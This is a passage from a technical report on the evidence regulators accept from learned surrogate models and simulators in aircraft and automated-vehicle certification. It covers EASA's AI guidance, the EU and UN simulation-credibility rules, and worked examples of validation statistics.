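- validate it on high-fidelity data it has not seen in training;
- monitor its outputs, with a person or an automatic fallback ready to step in when inputs leave the agreed range.

Much of the accompanying paperwork follows EASA's AI concept paper, its proposed guidance for learned functions in aviation.

The contractor's plan in ZHAW's *Case study training material* (2024) has "no static final model", because the simulation keeps adapting as the aircraft changes and new data arrive. This is useful for maintenance but fits poorly with certification. It would be simpler to freeze one version for the approval and keep a separate one up to date.

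These are the contractor's views. Three EASA staff co-wrote the conference paper, but the project's reports carry a disclaimer that they don't necessarily reflect EASA's position and don't bind the agency. At the first workshop, participants asked whether EASA might accept an AI-based model as evidence when there are few flight tests. *Report on the Stakeholder Workshops* (Righi and Pedrioli, 2024) records the question but no answer. In its own memorandum, EASA leaves established mixes of analysis and testing in place and asks manufacturers to seek early agreement if they want to rely more on simulation.

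Neither the memorandum nor the MODEL-SI reports cite an aircraft approval that rests on a learned surrogate alone. A manufacturer and an authority could have agreed on one without publishing it, but the project gives little reason to expect that, since its final slides list reliability as something that needs to improve before such models can be used in certification.

### Letting a surrogate choose the load cases

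A maker can avoid most of these difficulties by using the surrogate only to search for the worst load cases. The surrogate predicts the load in thousands of cases, and engineers recompute the worst ones with a method the authority already accepts. As in early design work, the surrogate then needs little approval of its own. The MODEL-SI team thought that using AI in a similar way, to find flight conditions with small safety margins, could save time for both makers and EASA.

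The danger is that nobody recomputes the true worst case. Suppose there are eight load cases and the maker can recompute only three. The table gives the bending moment, in kilonewton-metres, where the wing joins the body.

| Case | Surrogate | Accepted method | Recomputed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 98 | yes |
| B | 97 | 99 | yes |
| C | 95 | 94 | yes |
| D | 90 | 91 | no |
| E | 88 | 87 | no |
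| F | 84 | 108 | no |
| G | 80 | 79 | no |
| H | 75 | 76 | no |

The maker recomputes A, B and C and takes 99 as the limit load. The surrogate was within about 2 percent on all three, but its training data had no example of a gust shaking the wing at its natural frequency, which happens in case F. The load in that case is 108, the true worst load and 9 percent above the maker's figure. Such peaks are realistic. When the MODEL-SI team included the drone's mass in a search for dangerous conditions, it found that the loads rose at one particular mass, probably because of resonance.

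If the maker builds the wing to bear exactly 1.5 times 99, it will bear 148.5, only about 1.38 times the true worst load. The wing would probably survive case F, but it doesn't meet the rule, and the error has used up part of an allowance meant for other things. A ground strength test wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the engineers would load the wing to 148.5 and it would pass.

Recomputing only the top of the list can't reveal the mistake either, because a case the surrogate badly underestimates never reaches the top. It can show only that the highest predictions are too high. The maker could also add an allowance for error to each prediction and recompute every case that then might exceed 99. An allowance of 15 percent would include D and E, but including F would take about 18 percent, far more than the maker would expect from the errors on A, B and C.

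A better check is to recompute a random sample of the rejected cases as well. If 100 of 10,000 cases have a hidden peak like F's, about 300 random runs give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If only 10 do, the maker needs about 2,600 runs, which uses up much of the computing time the surrogate was meant to save. For narrow peaks, using physics takes less computation. The structural model gives the wing's natural frequencies at each weight, so engineers can pick out the gusts that would excite them and recompute those cases however the surrogate ranks them, which would have caught case F. The maker should then add the new results to the training data and repeat the whole search, since the same gap may have hidden other cases.

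## Simulated driving tests in vehicle approval

Makers of self-driving vehicles use simulated drives alongside track and road tests when they apply for approval. A computer runs the vehicle's own driving software, feeds it artificial sensor readings and calculates how the vehicle would respond to the software's commands. The simulation is the surrogate, and the track or road test is the reference. Type approval covers every vehicle built to the approved design, so a fault that the simulation misses will be in all of them.

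The simulator is a chain of models, which regulators call a toolchain. One model produces what the cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) would record. Another calculates how the vehicle moves, and a third controls the other traffic. Some models are mostly physics equations with a few fitted values, while others are neural networks trained on recorded drives.

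### Why road miles are not enough

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) contains the European rules for fully automated vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area or along a set route, and for automated parking. The manufacturer must show that the vehicle adds no risk compared with a manually driven one doing a similar job. The regulation gives an indicative measure of one death per ten million hours of operation, though the manufacturer may justify a different one.

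To show by road testing alone that a vehicle meets that figure with 95 percent confidence, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours of driving without a death. A hundred vehicles running day and night would take 34 years. One death would raise the total to about 47 million hours, and after a major software update the earlier hours might no longer count as evidence.

Most of those hours would also be uneventful. A pedestrian rarely steps out from behind a parked van into the path of a test car, but a simulator can safely stage that thousands of times, varying the speed, distance or light level each time.

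The regulation also forbids approval based on simulation alone. It lists tests that the approval authority must conduct or witness if they fit the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it is designed to drive. In these tests, a dummy pedestrian crosses at 5 km/h, a cyclist crosses at 15 km/h, and a car cuts in at various distances. The authority chooses the combinations of speed, target and road shape, and may add scenarios, so the manufacturer can't prepare only for a known list. However, a few dozen track tests still cover a tiny part of the situations the vehicle will meet.

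### What the maker has to show about its simulator

Annex III, Part 4 of the regulation sets out a credibility assessment for the toolchain. The manufacturer writes a "simulation handbook" covering the points below, and the authority assesses it. The assessment is supposed to define the limits within which the simulator may support the approval.

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, explains how to meet these requirements in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, edited by Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024). This guidance is voluntary and can't add obligations.

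**Management of the toolchain.** The maker keeps every simulator version that produced data for the approval, describes what changed between versions, and can trace each result to the version that produced it. Otherwise it could validate one version and run the approval tests on another. The maker may carry over earlier results to a new version instead of repeating the whole assessment, but how much it may carry over after a large change is a matter of judgement.

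The maker has to explain why it trusts the competence of the people who validate the simulator and those who use it, and show that it follows a quality standard such as ISO 9001. The authority has to rely on these people's work, but it may not replace the maker's judgement of them with its own. If part of the simulator comes from a supplier, the maker also has to explain why it trusts that part.

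**Input data.** The maker must document the data used to validate the models, show that the data cover the functions it wants to simulate, and describe how it fitted the models' parameters. It must also consider how sensor noise and gaps in the data affect those parameters. Models with random elements are acceptable if the maker states how much their results vary and can rerun a case exactly, so that an inspector can reproduce an old result. Engineers usually make this possible by storing the random number generator's seed. The car rules are more lenient here than the draft European rules for drug factories, which would exclude models that give different outputs for the same input.

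The maker states what the simulator is for, what it leaves out and how accurate it has to be. If a shuttle will drive only in towns, for example, the JRC guidance lets the maker leave motorway speeds out of the validation. The maker also has to justify how far simulated and real results may differ. How closely the authority examines a model depends on how much the approval relies on it and how badly people could be hurt if it is wrong. The FDA uses almost the same two factors for drug models.

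**Verification** checks whether the software correctly solves the equations its designers intended, regardless of how well those equations describe a real road. The maker looks for coding errors, estimates rounding and similar errors, and varies the inputs to find which ones matter most. The maker also has to search widely for combinations of inputs that make the simulator behave unrealistically.

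The maker validates the simulator by comparing its results with those of physical tests. It may compare detection rates, positions over time or when the brakes come on. It can validate the sensor and vehicle models separately or test the whole chain. Ciuffo and colleagues recommend doing both, using validation scenarios that differ from those used to fit the models.

The manufacturer estimates the uncertainty in the models' inputs, fitted parameters and structure, and works out how much it could change the final result. It then adds "proper safety margins" where necessary. The regulation doesn't set a size for these margins.

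The authority must assess these documents. It may also run physical tests to check the complete simulator and audit the maker later. After approval, the maker reports serious crashes without delay and certain other problems, including any driving outside the ODD, within a month. Its yearly report must show that the vehicles perform on the road as predicted in the assessment. This is a useful check on the simulator, but it comes after the vehicles are on the road, when a pedestrian may already have been injured.

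### Extrapolating from the validated scenarios

One sentence in Part 4, which is hard to reconcile with the rest, requires the maker to choose enough validation scenarios that the simulator will perform "in the same manner" in other scenarios. The NRC's generic safety case for reactor fuel does nearly the opposite, generally allowing a formula to be used only where tests have checked it.

The car rule makes some sense because each scenario combines several conditions. Engineers may have validated the brake model on a wet road and the camera model at dusk, but never both together. If each model represents the physics well, they have reason to trust the combination. Ciuffo and colleagues want each part validated separately because they expect the simulator to be used beyond its validated scenarios. They also ask the maker to state bounds beyond which nobody should trust the results.

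The argument is weaker where the parts affect each other. For example, spray from a wet road can spoil a camera image at dusk, and neither separate validation would have covered that combination. A few physical tests of such combinations would be better evidence than more tests of the parts.

### How close is close enough

Part 4 sets no numerical limit on how far a simulation may differ from reality. Ciuffo and colleagues write that there are so many kinds of simulator that setting meaningful thresholds for all of them is "practically impossible". The driving-simulator vendor rFpro gives much the same explanation in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*.

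One of the measures in the JRC guidance compares the boxes that the driving software draws around an object in the real and simulated tests. It divides the area where the two boxes overlap by the total area they cover, so a perfect match scores 1. If the simulated box is 10 centimetres too far to one side, the score is about 0.89 for a car 1.8 metres wide but only 0.67 for a pedestrian half a metre wide. With a single pass mark, the same error could therefore be acceptable for the car but not for the pedestrian. An error of 10 centimetres also matters much more in a narrow parking space than on an empty motorway.

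Some of the other suggested measures need care. The correlation between a simulated and a real signal shows whether they have the same shape, but not whether they have the same size. If the simulated shuttle always brakes exactly twice as hard as the real one, the correlation is still 1, a perfect score. The formula in the guidance also drops the minus sign, so an upside-down copy of the real signal scores 1 as well. The guidance includes other measures that catch these errors. One of them separates errors in size from errors in timing, and engineers also use it to validate simulated crash tests of aircraft seats.

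The guidance also suggests a t-test, which asks whether an average difference is too large to be due to chance. The simulator passes unless the test shows it to be wrong. Suppose the simulated shuttle always stops 1.2 metres short of a pedestrian. In five track runs, the real shuttle stops 0.3 metres closer on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. The test statistic is

t = 0.3 × √5 / 0.3 ≈ 2.24

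With five runs, the difference is significant only if its t-statistic exceeds 2.78, which it does not, so the simulator passes. If the maker does 20 runs and gets the same average and scatter, the simulator fails. A 95/95 limit, as used for reactor fuel, makes passing easier as the number of runs increases, because its margin shrinks.

| | 5 track runs | 20 track runs |
|---|---|---|
| t-test statistic | 2.24 | 4.47 |
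| Simulator fails above | 2.78 | 2.09 |
| Result of the t-test | passes | fails |
| 95/95 margin | 1.56 m | 1.02 m |
| Is the simulated gap of 1.2 m enough? | no | yes |

The maker is better off testing less under the t-test, but under the 95/95 limit it has to test more before it can claim that the shuttle stops in time.

Nuclear regulators fix the confidence with which the margin must cover a formula's error, not the size of the error. A car regulator could do the same without setting one limit in centimetres for every simulator, which weakens the argument that no general limit is possible. It would still have to decide which scenarios count, because the margin in the table covers only repeat runs of one scenario. The maker picks the validation scenarios, so they aren't a random sample of what the shuttle will meet.

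Leaving the decision to the assessor has advantages. An assessor can demand more accuracy where a small error would hurt someone, and can notice when a manufacturer has validated its simulation mostly on easy cases. A fixed pass mark would give the manufacturer a reason to choose scenarios that raise its score.

The maker proposes the tolerance, and Part 4 doesn't clearly require it to do so before seeing the results. Two authorities may also judge the same handbook differently. Since an EU type approval granted in one member state is generally valid in the others, a maker has some reason to apply to the more lenient authority. Fixing the tolerance in advance, as EMA does when it asks for parallel testing of a drug model, would easily solve the first problem and still let the assessor judge whether the tolerance is sensible.

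### When part of the simulator is learned

Conventional sensor simulation builds a scene from 3D models and calculates how light or laser pulses bounce off them. A neural sensor model learns from recorded drives and generates what a camera or lidar would have recorded from a slightly different position. The images can look very realistic, and nobody has to model the scene by hand. Other networks learn from recordings how drivers and pedestrians behave, and then control the simulated traffic.

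Part 4 applies to any simulation model, although neither it nor the JRC guidance mentions simulators of this kind. Part 4's definitions fit a neural network rather well. It defines a model parameter as a value that engineers can't observe directly and must infer from real-world data, which describes a network's weights. By that definition, training is a form of calibration, and the maker has to document it.

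Other requirements fit learned models less well. The maker should give a range or distribution for each critical parameter it can't determine exactly, which is reasonable for tyre friction but not for each of several million weights. It is more practical to train several networks separately and see where their outputs differ, as the reactor-fuel benchmark did with its 48 models. Part 4 similarly recommends comparing different modelling approaches.

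The JRC guidance includes a scale from 0 to 3 for how a model works, borrowed from earlier work on simulation. Models based fully on physics get 3, and models that only fit data get 0, because they may work only in the range used to fit them. A learned sensor model would probably get 0 or 1. A low grade doesn't exclude the model, since a simulator gets separate grades for validation and other matters, and the maker and the authority agree on the level the simulator needs. The low grade is still fair, because the car rules rely on extrapolation and there is little reason to trust a network far from its training data.

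The maker's choice of error measure for a learned sensor model matters a great deal, because some measures barely change when the model makes a dangerous error. One method in the guidance divides the ground around the vehicle into cells and marks each as occupied or free. Suppose there are 10,000 cells, 500 of them occupied, and the model leaves out a pedestrian who fills four. The simulated grid still agrees with the real one in 99.96 percent of cells, and the ratio of simulated to real occupied cells is 0.992. Both scores are nearly perfect, but the simulated shuttle would not brake for the missing pedestrian.

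Ciuffo and colleagues warn that small sensor discrepancies can greatly affect the driving software, so they also describe an "implicit" comparison, in which engineers run that software on both the real and the simulated sensor data and compare the objects it detects. This would reveal the missing pedestrian. However, the result holds only for the version of the software tested. A faint flaw in the generated images that did not affect the old version might affect a later one, so the maker should repeat the comparison after an update.

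The comparison can also miss a weakness that the simulator and the driving software share. If a company trains both on the same recorded drives, and those drives include hardly any wheelchair users at night, the simulator may render them poorly and the software may fail to recognise them. Test recordings from another city or fleet would help more than extra recordings from the same city and fleet.

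The guidance suggests validating the whole chain in three stages. Engineers first replay a recorded drive and compare the simulated sensor data with the real data, then compare what the software detects in each, and finally let the software drive. For a learned sensor model, the last stage is by far the hardest. During a replay, the simulated vehicle follows the recorded path, so the network stays close to its training data. Once the software brakes or swerves, the network has to generate views that no camera recorded, and the vehicle is likely to swerve in the scenarios that matter most.

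Simulated traffic raises a different problem, because there is no single correct way for another driver to behave, so engineers can compare only the overall pattern. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, one of those in the guidance, measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Suppose 1 percent of real cut-ins are dangerously close, and the learned drivers never cut in that close but otherwise behave identically. The largest gap is then 0.01, and the test would need roughly 37,000 real and 37,000 simulated cut-ins for a gap that small to count as significant. Counting the dangerous cut-ins requires far less data. If the simulator were realistic, the chance of seeing none in 300 cut-ins would be only about 5 percent. The maker has to know beforehand which behaviour is dangerous, but this isn't hard for cut-ins.

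### What changed in March 2026

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the 2022 rules, mainly to cover automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself and returns to its user. Before the amendment, makers could register at most 1,500 driverless vehicles of each type per year in the EU. The European Commission wants to lift that limit for parking first, and added technical requirements in preparation.

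The new annex caps the car's speed at 30 km/h and requires it to avoid colliding with anyone or anything in its way. The maker declares the smallest road user that the system can detect, and testers place an object of that size at several difficult spots, such as behind a curve or at the top of a ramp. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria for these tests.

The amendment left the credibility assessment for simulators unchanged. The authority therefore now sets the criteria for physical parking tests, while the maker still proposes the tolerance for the simulator. Parking would have been a good place to try a numerical limit, since speeds are low and the physical tests are cheap to repeat.

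### The UN rules

Many countries outside the EU base their vehicle rules on texts agreed at the United Nations. The UN regulation on driver control assistance systems, which help with steering and speed while the driver stays responsible, has an annex on the credibility of virtual toolchains. The annex has almost the same title as the European Part 4. Assistance systems depend partly on how an attentive driver reacts, which a simulator may also get wrong.

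In June 2026, a UN forum adopted new rules for vehicles that drive themselves. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. There are two texts because countries belong to two different agreements. One is a UN Regulation for countries that recognise each other's approvals, and it is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft, provisionally numbered 185, to member countries on 30 July 2026. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it can't take effect before late January 2027.

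The other text is a Global Technical Regulation, which is also meant for countries that don't use type approval, such as the United States. It isn't directly binding. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, each country is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the regulation, and any country that can't do so must explain why in writing.

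Both texts go beyond the three uses in the European regulation. They also cover motorway driving systems that may ask a person to take over, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Both texts centre on a safety case. At a March session recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group said the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in use than on strict pass/fail tests. The draft global text set no single performance metric, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by the law firm Sidley.

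During the drafting, the European Commission proposed an explanation of how assessors choose their own confirmatory tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the proposal would allow assessors to run these tests in simulation, within the simulator's scope. They could then try far more scenarios than a track allows. But if an assessor uses the manufacturer's simulator, the test checks the vehicle but not the simulator, so an error in the simulator would affect both parties' results in the same way.

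Much will depend on a guidance document that countries are still finishing, which could be adopted in March 2027 according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The drafters discussed AI, since GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2025) lists a proposal to clarify the global regulation's statement on the use of AI. A separate UN group is collecting definitions and examples of AI in vehicles, and the group's reference document is due in June 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

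### Learned functions inside the car

The simulator stays at the maker's offices, but the vehicle has learned parts of its own, such as the network that recognises pedestrians in camera images. For these parts, makers can use ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on road vehicles and AI that the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024. It builds on ISO 26262, which covers faults such as a broken sensor or a software bug, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as low sun blinding a camera.

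When a network misses a pedestrian in an unusual costume, engineers can't find the fault by reading the code. Under ISO/PAS 8800, the manufacturer therefore derives safety requirements for the learned component from those for the whole vehicle, and controls how data is collected, labelled and split. The manufacturer then tests the component against those requirements, argues that the remaining risk is acceptable, and continues to monitor performance on the road. The specification does not set a general minimum accuracy for networks.

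ISO/PAS 8800 mainly covers parts installed in the vehicle, so following it doesn't show that a learned simulator is accurate. However, a maker may use the simulator to test one of those parts, such as the network that recognises pedestrians. If the simulated pedestrians are easier to recognise than real ones, the network can meet its requirements in simulation but not on the road.

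## Europe's proposed rules for learned functions in aviation

Aircraft makers would also like to install learned components, for instance to find other aircraft in a camera image or estimate a helicopter's weight in flight. EASA has been preparing rules for them since 2020. The NRC staff would in principle accept even a guessed reactor-fuel formula if it passed its tests, but EASA also wants to control how engineers collect the data and train the model. EASA's approach follows from how aviation authorities already treat software.

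### Tracing every line of code

Makers of airborne software follow a standard called DO-178C in the United States and ED-12C in Europe. The developer derives software requirements from the aircraft's requirements, then traces every line of code to one of them. If any code can't be traced, the developer has to remove or explain it, because it might do something the requirements don't call for. For the most critical software, tests also have to exercise every decision in the code.

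This attention to process compensates for the limits of testing. A failure that could destroy a large aeroplane should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. To demonstrate that rate with 95 percent confidence by testing alone, a maker would need three billion hours without a failure.

A neural network passes these checks too easily. The code that runs it may be a few dozen lines that multiply numbers, add them up and replace negative results with zero. Each line traces to a requirement such as "compute the weighted sum", and a single test input will probably exercise all of them. The testing is then complete by the usual measures, yet nobody knows whether the network's answers are right. Those answers depend on thousands of weights, none of which traces to a requirement. EASA (2026) likewise warns, in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, that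 passing requirements down from the system to its parts may not fully describe how a learned component behaves.

Sometimes nobody can write the requirement. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025), in *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, mention perception in poor visibility as a problem that conventional engineering can't readily solve. No engineer can list the pixel values that make up a distant aircraft in haze. The requirement is easier to write for a surrogate that predicts a number, and can be as simple as "within 3 percent of the true weight".

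### Who acts on the output

EASA's main guidance so far is a 283-page concept paper that covers machine learning, including deep learning. Its second issue came out in March 2024. EASA doesn't consider the paper definitive, but may refer to it in the documents that set conditions for a particular certification project.

EASA sorts AI into four levels, and this issue of the concept paper covers Levels 1 and 2. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

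| Level | What the AI does | A weight estimator at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | processes information, with no link to decisions | records weights for later analysis |
| 1 | assists a person | shows the pilot the weight |
| 2 | acts automatically while a person oversees it | limits the climb of a heavy helicopter, and the pilot can override it |
| 3 | acts with little or no human intervention at the time | decides whether a cargo drone may take off |

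The levels describe who acts and do not measure how severe an error would be. A pilot who trusts a wrong number on a Level 1 display could still try to take off in a helicopter that is too heavy to climb. The concept paper therefore also adjusts its objectives to the risk.

In its conference paper, EASA applies similar reasoning to AI tools used on the ground. A tool may need no approval of its own if someone independently checks all of its output, but it needs approval if people rely on unchecked output in safety-related work. By this test, a surrogate that picks an aircraft's worst load cases would probably need approval, because nobody recomputes most of the cases it rejects.

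### From a V to a W

The concept paper centres on learning assurance, EASA's term for planned and documented control of a learned component's data, training and testing. EASA worked out the steps between 2019 and 2021 with Daedalean, a Swiss company that was developing camera-based avionics and so had its own interest in a workable route to approval. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the result.

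Engineers usually draw the development of an aircraft system as a V. Requirements run down the left side, from the whole system to its smallest parts, and tests run up the right side in the opposite order. For a learned component, EASA adds a second V in the middle for the data and the training, which makes a W:

1. Engineers write the requirements for the learned component.
2. They collect, label and process the data, and split them into training, validation and test sets.
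3. Before training, they choose the error measure, the kinds of model to try and the method for picking a winner.
4. They train the candidates and use the validation set to choose one.
5. They evaluate that model on the test set, study where it fails and pass the results to the safety assessment.
6. They convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer.
7. They check the converted model's speed, memory use and accuracy.
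8. They check independently that everyone used the data correctly and that the data match the requirements.

Tests of the complete system then follow in the usual way.

Step 4 does not use the test set. Engineers may evaluate more than one model on it, but Cima and colleagues want them to control this carefully, because otherwise the guarantee of performance on new data may no longer hold.

Step 7 is necessary because the installed model may differ from the one that passed step 5. An aircraft's computer often has less memory than the one used for training, so engineers may round the weights. Rounding 0.4137 to the nearest sixty-fourth, for example, gives 0.4063. One such change hardly matters, but a network has thousands of weights, and the test score is for the unrounded version. The NRC staff similarly call for a complete revalidation when an analyst moves a formula to a different computer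 code.

### The limits of a weight estimator

*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) is about estimating a helicopter's weight with a learned model, a surrogate for weighing it on scales. Pilots normally add up the weight of the fuel, people and baggage before take-off, but someone may guess the baggage weight wrong. A heavier helicopter needs more power to hover, so a network could estimate the weight from the engine torque and a few other readings. The design and figures below are hypothetical.

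EASA distinguishes between the operational domain (OD), the conditions in which the whole system has to work, and the operational design domain (ODD), which in aviation means the conditions for which engineers design the learned component. If the cockpit has to show the aircraft's weight throughout the flight, the OD covers the whole flight. The network works only in a steady hover, so its ODD is much smaller. The rest of the time, conventional software takes the last estimate and subtracts the fuel burned since.

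| Parameter | Range in the ODD | Limit on combinations | Can the aircraft check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine torque | 40 to 100 percent | none | yes |
| Altitude | 0 to 4,000 m | none | yes |
| Air temperature | −30 to 45 °C | within 30 °C of the standard value for the altitude | yes |
| Rotor speed | 97 to 103 percent | none | yes |
| Height above ground | 20 to 100 m | none | yes |
| Wind | below 5 knots | none | not reliably |

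The limit on combinations excludes unrealistic pairs of altitude and temperature that the separate ranges would allow. In the standard atmosphere, the temperature is 15 °C at sea level and falls by 6.5 °C per 1,000 metres. At 4,000 metres it is therefore −11 °C, and the upper limit of the operational design domain (ODD) is 19 °C. A reading of 45 °C at that altitude is within both separate ranges but almost certainly means the sensor is broken. The limit excludes about 23 percent of the area defined by the two ranges, so the engineers no longer need data there.

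They do need data everywhere else. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) explains that EASA requires evidence that the ODD has no safety gaps. The paper suggests dividing the ODD into hypercubes, small boxes with one dimension for each input. Engineers can then count the data in each box. This catches gaps involving three or more inputs, which the NRC reviewers' plots of two inputs at a time can miss.

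The number of boxes makes this difficult. Dividing each of five inputs into ten slices gives 100,000 boxes, and a 95/95 limit by Wilks's method would take 59 independent tests in each, or 5.9 million in total. Recording a hover once a second adds few independent tests, because the readings are nearly identical. Using four slices reduces the total to 1,024 boxes and about 60,000 tests, but each box then spans 1,000 metres of altitude and can easily contain a gap of its own. The limit on temperature removes some boxes, but not enough to solve the problem.

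In flight, a runtime monitor checks the readings against the ranges and the temperature rule. If a check fails, the monitor blanks the network's estimate and the pilot goes back to the load calculation. But a torque sensor that reads 5 percent low stays within its range. For an ideal rotor, the power needed to hover is proportional to weight raised to the exponent 1.5, so a 3,000-kilogram helicopter would appear about 100 kilograms too light. Comparing the first estimate of each flight with the load calculation would help detect this error.

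Wind is harder to monitor. A rotor needs less power to hover in a steady wind, which again makes the helicopter seem lighter than it is. The wind limit belongs in the ODD, but the pilot has to enforce it because ordinary airspeed sensors are too unreliable at such low speeds for the monitor to do so.

### What MLEAP found

EASA's objectives call for evidence that engineers don't always know how to produce. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), this includes measurable bounds on how well a model's performance holds up on new data, and evidence that the model behaves stably across the whole operational design domain (ODD). EASA therefore started a two-year research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find suitable methods. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out and finished in May 2024.

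The MLEAP consortium tried methods on three tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and replacing the tables in a collision-avoidance system for drones. For networks of moderate size, it obtained precise bounds on the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's performance on the data available to engineers and on new data. For deep networks, the bounds were inconclusive. Some measures that researchers use in such bounds even gave better values for models that generalised worse.

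A simple textbook bound shows how loose these guarantees can be. Count a prediction as a failure if it is more than 3 percent off. With 95 percent confidence, the failure rate on new data exceeds the rate on the training data by at most

√((b ln 2 + ln 20) / 2n)

where b is the number of bits needed to store the weights and n is the number of independent training examples. A network with 10,000 weights of 8 bits each has 80,000 bits. With 100,000 examples, the bound comes to 53 percentage points, so a network that fails on 1 percent of its training data could fail on 54 percent of new data without breaking the guarantee. To bring the bound down to 1 point, the engineers would need about 277 million examples. With only 100 weights, the original 100,000 examples give a bound of 5.3 points. Researchers have tighter bounds than this one, but the way it worsens with size fits what the MLEAP team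 saw.

Held-out data give a much tighter bound. If the engineers test one finished network on 10,000 fresh examples, b drops out of the formula and the bound is 1.2 points, however large the network is. This is still far above the failure rates aviation works with. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one prediction in 100,000 fails, the engineers would need about 300,000 independent tests without a failure. All of these figures assume that conditions in service resemble the data, so the ODD and its monitor are at least as important as the statistics.

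The results on data completeness were weaker. The MLEAP consortium identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether a data set is complete and representative, and none of the tools it tested could isolate even a few of them. The tools helped organise the work, but experts still had to interpret their output.

Robustness checks were mostly local. Engineers might prove that the weight estimate changes by less than 1 percent when the torque changes slightly around one flight condition, but the proof would not cover other conditions. Mathematical proofs become difficult for large networks, and when a model has many inputs, random sampling leaves most of the input space untested. The consortium recommends combining methods, and would consider relying on field trials and expert judgement alone only where a failure would do little harm.

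The target for the photographs was 95 percent accuracy, but the consortium also points out that engineers need to know how the remaining errors are distributed. If lightning strikes caused 5 percent of the damage, a detector that missed all of it but found everything else would still catch 95 percent of the damage.

### The proposal of November 2025

On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. The proposal is split into an explanatory note and a set of detailed specifications, called DS.AI, with methods of compliance that EASA would accept. EASA presents these aviation rules as its response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act, which applies across industries.

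The specifications deal with AI assurance, human factors and ethics, according to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. EASA's own explanation of these themes shows what a maker would have to provide:

- **AI assurance** covers requirements, data quality, testing, robustness, control of versions and monitoring in service, all tied to the aircraft's safety assessment. In the concept paper, learning assurance belongs here.
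- **Human factors** means giving the pilot or controller a workable role, with training, alerts and a way to override the system and recover. EASA adds that simply putting a person "in the loop" is not enough.
- **Ethics** covers fairness and public confidence, which matters little for a weight estimator but more for a system that assesses pilots in training.

The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, and both supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. Almost every surrogate uses supervised learning, because it learns from examples whose answers the reference supplies. EASA has left generative AI for later, whereas the draft European rules for drug factories would keep it out of critical uses.

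The W-shaped process behind the proposal is poorly suited to a model that keeps learning in service, because test results apply only to the version tested and each new version would have to go through the later steps again.

The consultation was due to last three months, but EASA kept it open until 10 March 2026. Ryan reports that EASA had not yet responded to the comments on 10 September. While the consultation was open, IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, published a position paper calling for regulators to certify AI to the same standard as any other aviation system. IFALPA also wants how AI produces its output to be open to scrutiny, and objects to "black box" systems.

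EASA agrees that AI must not lower safety expectations. The pilots' demand for openness is harder to meet, because a neural network's parameters explain very little, even though anyone with the file can inspect them. Read strictly, that demand would rule out most neural networks, whereas EASA wants only as much explanation as the use requires. For a display of the aircraft's weight, a pilot probably gains more from knowing when the estimate is unreliable than from knowing how the network reached it.

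A second proposal is meant to apply the general specifications to particular areas of aviation. EASA's plan for the rulemaking lists regulations on aircrew, air traffic management, aerodromes and drone traffic, among others. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, expected the second proposal in 2026, but it had not appeared by September. Until it does, a manufacturer can see what EASA is likely to require but not exactly how those requirements will fit into the rules for a particular aircraft.

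The technical guidance has moved ahead of the rules. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. It extends the guidance to Level 3 AI, to symbolic AI (which works from explicit rules), and to reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error). Engineers can train such a model in a simulator and freeze it before installation, so accepting reinforcement learning would not by itself mean accepting models that learn in flight.

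### A joint standard still in draft

EASA's documents mostly set objectives. For detailed methods, the agency is relying partly on a standard that European and American engineers are writing together, to be called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In 2019, EUROCAE, which writes European aviation standards, and its American counterpart, SAE International, set up the committee that is writing the standard. The committee's members come from industry, aviation authorities and universities (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025).

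EUROCAE (2026) calls the standard the first international one for developing and certifying AI in aircraft and ground equipment, though its current title mentions only machine learning. Because the standard is for aircraft and ground equipment, a surrogate used only in a design office, such as one that searches for critical loads, seems to fall outside it.

The committee released a draft for comment in August 2025 and aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE now gives a target of 31 December 2026, and the standard was still a draft on 2 October, according to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026). The delay matters because EASA's concept paper leaves some methods of compliance open until the standard is further along.

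EUROCAE's page on the committee describes AI systems as fundamentally non-deterministic. This is misleading for the simplest case, a frozen network, which gives the same output for the same input if the computer does the arithmetic in the same way.

### The American approach

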